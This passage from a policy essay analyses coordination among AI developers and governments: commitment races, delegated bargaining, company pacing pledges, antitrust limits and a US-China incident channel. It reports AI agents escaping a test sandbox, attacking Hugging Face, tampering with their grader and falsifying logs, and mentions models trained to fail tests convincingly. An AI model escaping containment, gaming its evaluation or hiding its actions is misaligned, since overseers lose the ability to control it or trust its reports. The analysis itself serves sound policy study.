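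Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with a related problem. If the United States seems likely to get very powerful AI first, a rival might fear for its survival and attack before that happens. They note that the same fear could lead rivals to develop AI more recklessly. The United States could try to show in advance that it would not use its power to threaten a rival's survival, but the promise would have to remain believable after the balance of power had changed, and perhaps after its leaders or their aims had changed too.

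These problems weaken many of the usual ways states reassure each other. A president could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, but American voters might not punish a broken promise that seemed to benefit them, and other governments might no longer have the means to punish it. Spending a lot of money on peaceful gestures would prove little, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early. It would gladly pay and wait until it was strong enough to do as it liked.

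Measures that make the promise harder to break later would be more useful. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the government could adopt a public procedure for changing those documents. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, though nobody yet knows how to build such limits reliably. They expect each measure to be weak alone and recommend combining several.

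The combination may not need to be perfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker state sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 40% chance that it would then use this advantage to destroy the weaker state. The overall danger is 20%. If the weaker state would risk a war only if the danger were above 15%, the United States doesn't have to remove all doubt about its intentions. Reducing the 40% to 25% would lower the overall danger to 12.5%. A leader that was certain to gain such an advantage would have to do much more.

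### When binding promises make things worse

A state that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. In the race with higher risks, each developer got 54 if both slowed down and 33 if both raced, while racing alone was worth only 50.4. Suppose developer A sets up a program that will race unless developer B hands over computing time worth 10 points. Without the program, B could safely refuse, since A would hurt itself by carrying out the threat. With it, B gets 44 by complying and at most 33 by refusing, so B complies, and A ends up with 64.

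Hardware that enforces an agreement could create similar opportunities. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules on the chips should expire after a few months, so nobody can keep using an old version. But if new rules need every major state's signature, any one of those states can threaten to withhold its signature and let the others' chips shut down. A state that had secretly unlocked its own chips would be in an especially strong position. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the signatories, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules while negotiations continued.

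B can best protect itself against A's program by binding itself first never to pay. If A knows this, it gains nothing by making the threat. But if A has already bound itself, both programs run as written, both developers race, and each gets 33. Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger *The Commitment Races problem* in a 2019 essay. Each side wants to commit first, so each may bind itself before thinking carefully or finding out what its rival has done. AI delegates could make this worse because they might exchange binding threats in seconds, before their principals had finished reading the first one.

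Haste also increases the risk of locking in bad terms. A training limit has to fall as algorithms improve, but if every major state must approve a stricter limit, the state least worried about the danger can block it. Rules that expire would force states to reconsider, but would also give each state a regular chance to demand concessions. Tying limits in advance to the results of danger tests, following the model of the seabed payments, would avoid a new bargain each time.

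*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, 2021) describes one way to deal with threats that go wrong, called a safe Pareto improvement. Before the delegates start bargaining, their principals jointly change the delegates' instructions so that neither principal can end up worse off than under the original instructions, however the delegates would have bargained. The principals don't have to agree on what a fair bargain would be, or predict how often talks will fail.

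Suppose A and B fear that their delegates will make incompatible commitments and start an all-out race. They tell the delegates to bargain as they otherwise would, except that if the commitments clash, both developers will keep running an agreed set of safety tests while they race. If the tests reduce the chance of catastrophe from 45% to 35%, each developer's expected payoff after a clash rises from 33 to 39. The change has no effect if the delegates reach a deal.

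This works only if the delegates don't become more stubborn. A delegate might make harsher demands if a clash would mean losing 15 points instead of 21, and the talks might then fail more often. The principals would have to design the delegates to bargain as though a clash still meant an all-out race, and each would need some way to confirm that the other had done so. They would also have to check that both developers ran the tests while racing, when each would have a strong reason to skip them.

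## Attempts at agreement between AI companies

Since 2018, AI companies have promised to slow down in certain circumstances, mostly without the inspectors, deposits or penalties that would make the promises hard to break. They went further after a serious security incident in July 2026, but Anthropic acted alone when it delayed its own training that November.

### Promises to stand aside or stop

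In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that a race in the last stage of building AGI would leave developers no time for safety precautions. It therefore said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

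OpenAI's promise to join a leading project could have made a race safer, because a company that joins the leader no longer has a reason to cut corners to overtake it. But a rival could hardly have relied on the promise, because OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the other project shared its values and how likely it was to succeed. If it put the chance of success at 45%, it could have kept racing. The promise would also have taken effect when it was hardest to keep, with AGI perhaps two years away.

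In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a statement, *Our principles* (2026), that does not include this promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman now expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger them. Euronews also quotes a blog post in which he compares AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold alone. If the main danger is one group controlling AGI, helping one careful project to win is no longer an obvious solution.

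Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable, and had committed it to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

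A company might make this change because, in the earlier race with lower risks, a developer that slowed down alone did worse than one that raced too. A developer with a long lead can pause and still be ahead when it resumes. But two closely matched companies would both be free to continue, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race is the most dangerous kind.

By June Anthropic had made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. Even if each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five would join is only 33%.

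### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused some of its training. It had no agreement with a rival at the time.

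OpenAI researchers were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that month. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate to slow down. Altman said on a podcast that they might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but these statements would fit an assurance game just as well, because they don't show whether a company would keep its word once it was sure the others were keeping theirs.

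On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

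Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies should start setting standards voluntarily, since laws take time to pass.

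Altman agreed and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. But they did not all mean the same thing by pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that withholds a model from its customers can still use it to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei.

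### Evaluators inside the companies

Any company can admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. They could also make a later agreement easier to enforce, because someone working inside the company might well notice a forbidden training run before it finishes. In the race with lower risks, a 43% chance of catching a cheat in time was enough to deter cheating.

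Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. But the blogger thezvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only part of a company can confirm that the rules are working in that part, but a rival would worry about the rest.

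Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article adds that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That gives Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for the state, so a bank can't replace them with more lenient ones.

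### What six companies signed with the president

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" the companies agreed to. The table compares each layer with what an outsider could realistically check.

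| Each company agreed to | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Very little, unless the company publishes its results or a model causes a visible incident |
| Empower an internal team to confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team exists |
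| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on assessments of the same controls | The auditor's identity and, if the company publishes them, its findings |
| Give an independent committee of the board oversight of the controls and reports from the teams and auditors | Who sits on the committee |

None of the four layers limits the size of a training run or requires a company to wait before starting one. A company could keep every promise and still race, so the accord did not test whether the rivals would give anything up for each other.

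The companies also chose their own examiners. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could therefore pass an easy test while another failed a hard one, and neither would learn much about the other's safety. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they settled on common tests at those meetings, a later agreement could tie training limits to the results. They also said that turning the four steps into law might make sense as the technology develops.

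### A delay that outsiders cannot confirm

Two months later Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research would continue during the delay, and that Anthropic would postpone pretraining again if its safeguards weren't ready in January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

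Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Work on safety and security can go ahead. Amodei wants a law that would make all leading developers wait about 60 to 90 days after a large advance, and let a regulator extend the wait.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model and makes no progress on the next one while it waits. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

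Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The company also decides which research counts as safety work. The only supporting evidence is Anthropic's statement, in the prospectus for its public share sale in November, that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know how much, and Anthropic released new models as recently as 9 November.

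A limit on how fast AI improves itself would be even harder to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. It contrasts this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

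OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by perplexity, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Companies could agree to limit how quickly it falls if they all tested their models on the same text. But perplexity might miss the improvements that companies make after pretraining. Publishing the figure before anyone had agreed to a limit could also reveal that a race was close.

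### Promises with penalties

The companies made these promises without agreeing on a penalty for breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a model to study what penalties could add. In the model, two developers race towards a prize in a series of steps. A developer that takes precautions pays for them and moves at normal speed. One that skips them moves faster, but may lose everything it has gained in a disaster.

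When the prize is large, the outcome depends on s and the risk of disaster. If s is 1.5, the developers as a group do better without precautions when the risk is below 33% (1 − 1/s). Above 78% (1 − 1/(3s)), they tend to take precautions without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from taking precautions but tend to skip them.

Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, the other can give up some of its own speed to slow the violator down, or an outside institution can slow the violator down instead. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. The researchers calculated which strategies would spread through a population of 100 developers that copied whoever was doing well.

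When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to promise did best. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers made the promise, kept it with others who made it, raced against anyone who refused, and punished cheats. Cheats could survive when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Penalties from an outside institution produced similar results, though weaker penalties worked less well in the middle range.

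Anthropic's pledge in June resembled the successful strategy in that it applied only if others joined, but it included no punishment. One AI company has no obvious way to slow another's training. A government could do so by imposing fines or refusing permission to train or release a model.

The model is also too optimistic about AI because it assumes that cheating is discovered and that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The 33% threshold therefore excludes the harm an AI catastrophe might do to everyone else. Developers in the model also learn from many races, while a race to very powerful AI may happen only once.

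### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

If two companies agreed to slow down, they might break American competition law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, like two carmakers agreeing to make fewer cars.

American courts treat such an agreement as illegal *per se* if its only purpose is to restrict output, and they won't consider whether it had good effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

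Safety is a poor defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cite, engineers had agreed not to compete on price. They argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. AI companies that blamed competition for unsafe models would be making much the same argument.

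Holland & Knight suggest that a court would look more favorably on companies that jointly paid for safety research but set their timetables independently. But setting timetables independently removes the mutual assurance that could make slowing down worthwhile.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects some joint projects from antitrust liability. Congress wrote it for companies that do research together, so it suits shared safety tests better than a promise not to train a model. Congress could create a new exemption for safety agreements, perhaps with a public body to approve the terms. Amodei's September essay mentions government mediation and waivers of competition law as ways to permit coordination.

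A simpler solution is a law that imposes the same limit on every leading developer. The companies would not need to agree with each other, the government could punish violations, and the law would cover companies that refused to join a voluntary pact. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November would work this way. But such a law needs political support, and Trump had rejected the September call for a slowdown.

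Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, so it can't fully explain why companies don't slow down more. Anthropic chose a delay of at least six weeks when it could legally have chosen a year. It faced the ordinary pressure of the race, and warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

### A safety agreement or a cartel?

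Companies that agree to hold back often do so at their customers' expense. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because established companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation and new ones can't. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to gain control of the rules that govern them.

This objection is strong against requirements that apply to every developer, such as compulsory audits, but weaker against limits that bind only the leaders. If Anthropic and OpenAI must wait 90 days and a smaller company doesn't have to, the smaller company has 90 days to catch up. Amodei would apply his proposed law to companies at or near the frontier, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how widely a regulator defines "near".

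AI negotiation could make collusion easier. Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help companies fix prices. As a hypothetical example, suppose two companies each have a cheaper model ready to sell. If both release their models, customers save $5 billion and each company loses $1 billion in profit. The companies could agree to delay the releases and claim that the models need further testing. A mediator that looked only for terms both companies preferred would recommend this deal, because the customers have no delegate in the talks.

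Restricting the mediator to safety terms wouldn't prevent this, since further testing is a safety term. Someone would have to check whether the tests were necessary. A regulator could take part through its own delegate, or the mediator could keep a sealed record for the competition authority. But the confidential mediator described earlier deletes its files so that rivals will trust it with their secrets. If companies knew an official might read their submissions, they would probably reveal less.

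Companies that wanted to use an AI mediator to agree on a slowdown would need the same antitrust exemption as companies that met in person. Competitors can break the law by coordinating through a middleman, and a court would have little reason to treat software differently.

### Did AI help to broker any of this?

None of the accounts cited here describes an AI system brokering the pledges or the accord. The companies may still have used their own models to draft or compare terms without announcing it. The public exchanges took place in essays, posts on the social network X and the accord itself.

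A broker might not have helped much in September, when the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within two days. The harder problems were what the companies could legally promise, how anyone would check that they kept their promises, and what would happen to a company that broke them. AI could have helped more with the details of the evaluators' access. If companies are withholding records to protect their intellectual property, the AI auditor described earlier might let evaluators learn more, as long as both sides trusted it.

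A confidential mediator might also help with pledges that depend on how many rivals join. Suppose company A would pause if one other did, B and C would each pause if two others did, D would pause only if all four others did, and E would never pause. If each company waits for the others to go first, none will pause. But if each privately told a mediator its condition, the mediator could tell A, B and C that they were all ready to pause together. Simple software could do this if the only question were how many join, but a language model would be more useful if the companies also disagreed about how long to pause or which research to exempt.

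## Attempts at agreement between the United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not cover developers in China. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race. Still, in September 2026 he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may build, but both would require the two governments to agree on terms.

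### What the two governments announced

Shortly before the summit, the two governments held a dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results.

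The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses the same wording. The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
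| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Beijing's foreign ministry later said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reports, but it went on writing "artificial intelligence".

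Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Many researchers use the word only for AI that far outperforms people. Under that definition, there would have been nothing to report through the new channel this year, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near that level. The difference hardly matters in a conversation, but it would determine whether a treaty limiting "super intelligence" applied to existing models or to none of them.

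Both lists leave out details the channel would need to work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Neither list names the offices that would send and receive the messages or gives a date for opening the channel.

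### What happened in November

Before the leaders met again, Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

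The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer aim from Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the military promise.

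The leaders discussed AI in November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue, exchanged the testing methods Bessent had described, or opened the channel.

The military promise doesn't specify how much human involvement it requires. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is "involved", and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Neither side can see who approved an attack by the other. The promise would be hardest to keep in a fast-moving war, when each side would be tempted to let machines decide. In peacetime it requires each side to give up almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that either government would accept a limit on something it wants now.

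### The incident channel as a small bargain

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and enters the control system of a Chinese power company. Beijing sees an intrusion from an American address and has to decide whether it is an attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident wasn't an attack. Both governments would gain if Washington could quickly explain what happened and Beijing could believe the explanation.

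To set up such a channel, the two governments must first agree on which events to report. Experts suggested different triggers to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies both ideas to invented cases.

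| Incident | Unauthorised access? | Serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a hospital's network and changes nothing | Yes | No |
| An agent accidentally shuts the hospital down | Yes | Yes |
| A model helps a criminal group release a dangerous virus | No | Yes |
| A model tries to escape from a company's test system and fails | No | No |

Neither trigger covers the last case, which might be the best warning of the four.

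Each government can tell the other about an AI safety incident only if it knows about it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress, and the accord that six companies signed with Trump in September sets no reporting duties or deadlines. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is designing a reporting system but can't enforce one, so the US government might learn of an incident from the newspapers. China's government has far more power over its companies, but several agencies share the oversight of AI, so a report might stall between ministries.

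Reporting also reveals secrets. An honest account of the power company incident would show how well the American model can hack, which flaw it used and perhaps what the company was testing. If nobody had fixed the flaw, the Chinese government could use it elsewhere. Each side would also learn from a series of such reports roughly how advanced the other's models were, and that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

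Whether a country does better to report an AI accident depends on how likely the other side is to discover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A loses 2 points in secrets and embarrassment if it reports an accident, and 20 if it says nothing and country B traces the intrusion and suspects an attack. A then does better to report once the chance of being traced exceeds 10%. The chance is probably higher than that when an agent from A shuts down a power station in B. But a model that nearly escapes from a laboratory in A leaves no traces in B, so A keeps quiet. The two governments would then use the channel mostly to report accidents that the other side was about to discover anyway, and would share few of the near misses from which both could learn how dangerous the technology has become. They could try to trade one near miss for another, but neither would know how many the other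 was holding back.

B must also be able to believe the report. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. A would be more convincing if, before B noticed anything, it sent the addresses the agent was using and a way to shut it down, because this would ruin a deliberate attack. Even then, A may be wrong about what happened. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

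These obstacles look manageable, because neither country wants a war over a software failure or can win the AI race by hiding one accident. Once a country has told its companies to report accidents and has chosen people to staff the channel, it gains little by breaking the arrangement. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information in it.

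### Where an AI tool could help

An AI mediator could start with the definition of an incident. Officials could give it each side's draft definition and a few thousand hypothetical cases, and it would pick out the cases that only one draft covered. The negotiators could then argue about twenty hard examples, which is easier than arguing about the word "serious". Either government could do much of this privately with its own tool.

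Software could also compare the texts line by line in both languages and flag, for example, that "by November" allows a meeting in October but "in November" does not. But governments sometimes leave differences in place on purpose. Trump can tell Americans that Xi liked his new term, while Beijing keeps using its own. If a tool had required a common word, the two sides might have spent the summit arguing about it.

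Officials could also use language models to rehearse. A model could generate incidents and send messages through the proposed channel, such as a report that reaches Beijing at three in the morning with a mistranslated technical term, and officials would find out who fails to pass it on. This is safer than asking models how Xi would react, because models readily escalated in the crisis games described earlier.

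Such a tool would not make a company confess to its government, or a government to its rival. It couldn't establish whether an intrusion was an accident unless someone supplied reliable logs. During a real incident, Chinese officials would be unlikely to want to enter what they knew into a model built by an American company.

### Why a limit on development is harder

A government risks a few secrets by joining an incident channel, but it might give up the chance to win the AI race by accepting a limit on training. At a panel reported on by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes bargaining especially difficult.

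In the earlier example of an unequal race, both sides agreed that the leader would win a race 90% of the time, and a slowdown suited both if it left the leader with a 64% to 98% chance of winning. If the laggard instead thinks it has a 40% chance of winning the race, not 10%, it values racing at 0.7 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20) = 36.4, up from 19.6. It will then refuse any slowdown that leaves the leader with more than about a 74% chance. If it puts its own chances in the race above 53%, no terms suit both sides. A shared estimate of the gap between the two sides could restore the range of terms acceptable to both, but a reliable estimate would need data on both countries' unreleased models.

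Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead in AI gives him more room to approve talks. But Bessent argues that American companies must keep that lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, a slowdown that shortened the lead would look unsafe, however much it reduced the risk of accidents.

The United States restricts chip exports to protect its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Easier access to chips would be an obvious American offer in return for a limit, because negotiators can adjust the number and quality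 of the chips. But those chips would also help China to race if the deal collapsed. The offer may also be worth less than it seems. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can already buy under licence, as it tries to build its own.

Washington also opposes limits in principle. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations to "control and suppress" AI, on the same day that he endorsed minimum guardrails. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". These statements leave room for an alert system or shared tests, but very little for an international body that could stop an American company from training a model. Some politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and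 ban superintelligence.

Accusations of theft make a joint pause look even worse. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo by Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. If that is right, Chinese developers could use a pause to copy what their American rivals had already built, and inspectors might help them do it. American companies that protected their models better would have less to lose from pausing. So security work that each country does for its own reasons could make a later limit easier to accept.

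### How much more is attainable?

McGuire thinks the current relationship may not allow much more than the modest results of the September summit, though he expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would have the two countries start by discussing how each sees the danger and what each can do at home to reduce it.

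Others have looked for technical work that rivals could share without helping each other race. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (April 2025), ask whether joint research in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. They conclude that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas. Verification suits joint research because a better way to check where chips are doesn't make anyone's model more capable, and because neither side will rely on a method that only the other understands.

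Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods falls partly within this safer area. The two sides could compare their rules on how many attempts a model should get at a task, which tools it may use and who should watch the test. Sharing the tasks is more sensitive, because a test of hacking skill can reveal which weaknesses a government knows about, and a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass or to fail convincingly.

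In a more ambitious proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, recommends a conditional treaty. The treaty would set a threshold of computing power above which AI development needs strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, their security and how each company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

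The condition makes the treaty easier to sign than an immediate halt. A government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little, because it expects never to have to pause, while a more worried government gets a promise that would take effect when it mattered. The seabed payments similarly suited states with different forecasts. But the disagreement would matter again if an audit went badly, because the more optimistic government would have to stop its best company, possibly just as that company was about to win, on the word of auditors whose judgement it might dispute. Agreeing on clear tests in advance would leave less room for dispute, but the government would still be tempted to let the company continue.

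The treaty also relies on institutes that are small or don't exist. The main American federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year. The British institute has almost $90 million, although British developers released one notable model last year and American developers released 59. Lee and Hedlin write that China has no single specialised body of this kind. They expect both countries to take a long time to reach binding and verifiable agreements.

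The sceptics are probably right about the next year or two. Still, an incident channel would require both governments to collect reports, employ technical staff and agree on what counts as dangerous, all of which a conditional treaty would also require. Drafting such a treaty now could also help if a serious accident suddenly made leaders willing to sign an agreement.

### Bargaining before anyone has won

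A treaty could also settle how the rivals will share the benefits of very powerful AI. In an essay mentioned above, finm argues for doing this early, because either rival might lose, which gives them a reason to insure each other.

The benefit is easiest to see if each extra share of the prize matters less than the one before. Suppose each state values a share at the square root of its size, so the whole prize of 100 is worth 10 and a quarter of it is worth 5. An even chance of winning everything is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a certain 25. Each state would prefer any guaranteed share above 25 to the gamble, so both would accept any split between 25–75 and 75–25. In general, if the leader wins with probability p, it needs at least p² of the prize and its rival needs at least (1 − p)², which leaves 2p(1 − p) to bargain over.

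| Leader's chance of winning | Shares for the leader that suit both | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 90% | 81 to 99 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 to almost 100 | 2 |

If the leader's chance of winning is 100%, there is no range of deals that both states would accept, because the leader has no risk of losing to insure against. McGuire describes a present race in which the United States leads but China believes it can catch up, which suggests that some of this range still exists. Overconfidence can also eliminate it. If each state in an even race is 80% sure of winning, each demands at least 64 out of 100, and no split can give both that much.

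The objection to such a deal is that it would bind people before anyone knows what the benefits of very powerful AI will be, or which of them will matter. The seabed payments are a warning about agreeing this early, because governments replaced them before any mine opened. The negotiators would also be dividing things that belong to every other country and to people not yet born.

The two states could set a date for reviewing the terms, but that would weaken the insurance the agreement gives each of them against falling behind. By the time of the review, one state may be far ahead and would then demand a better deal. The other could lose the protection it had made concessions for just when it needed it.

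A smaller promise avoids some of this difficulty. The rivals could agree only that the loser will get at least 10% of the prize. In the even race above, each would then have an equal chance of getting 90 or 10, which is worth about 6.3 on the same scale, compared with 5 for no deal and 7.1 for an even split. The minimum share therefore provides almost two-thirds of the benefit of an even split, while the race still decides who gets the remaining four-fifths of the prize. A winner would also gain less by breaking a promise to give up 10% than by breaking a promise to give up half, although something would still have to enforce the promise.
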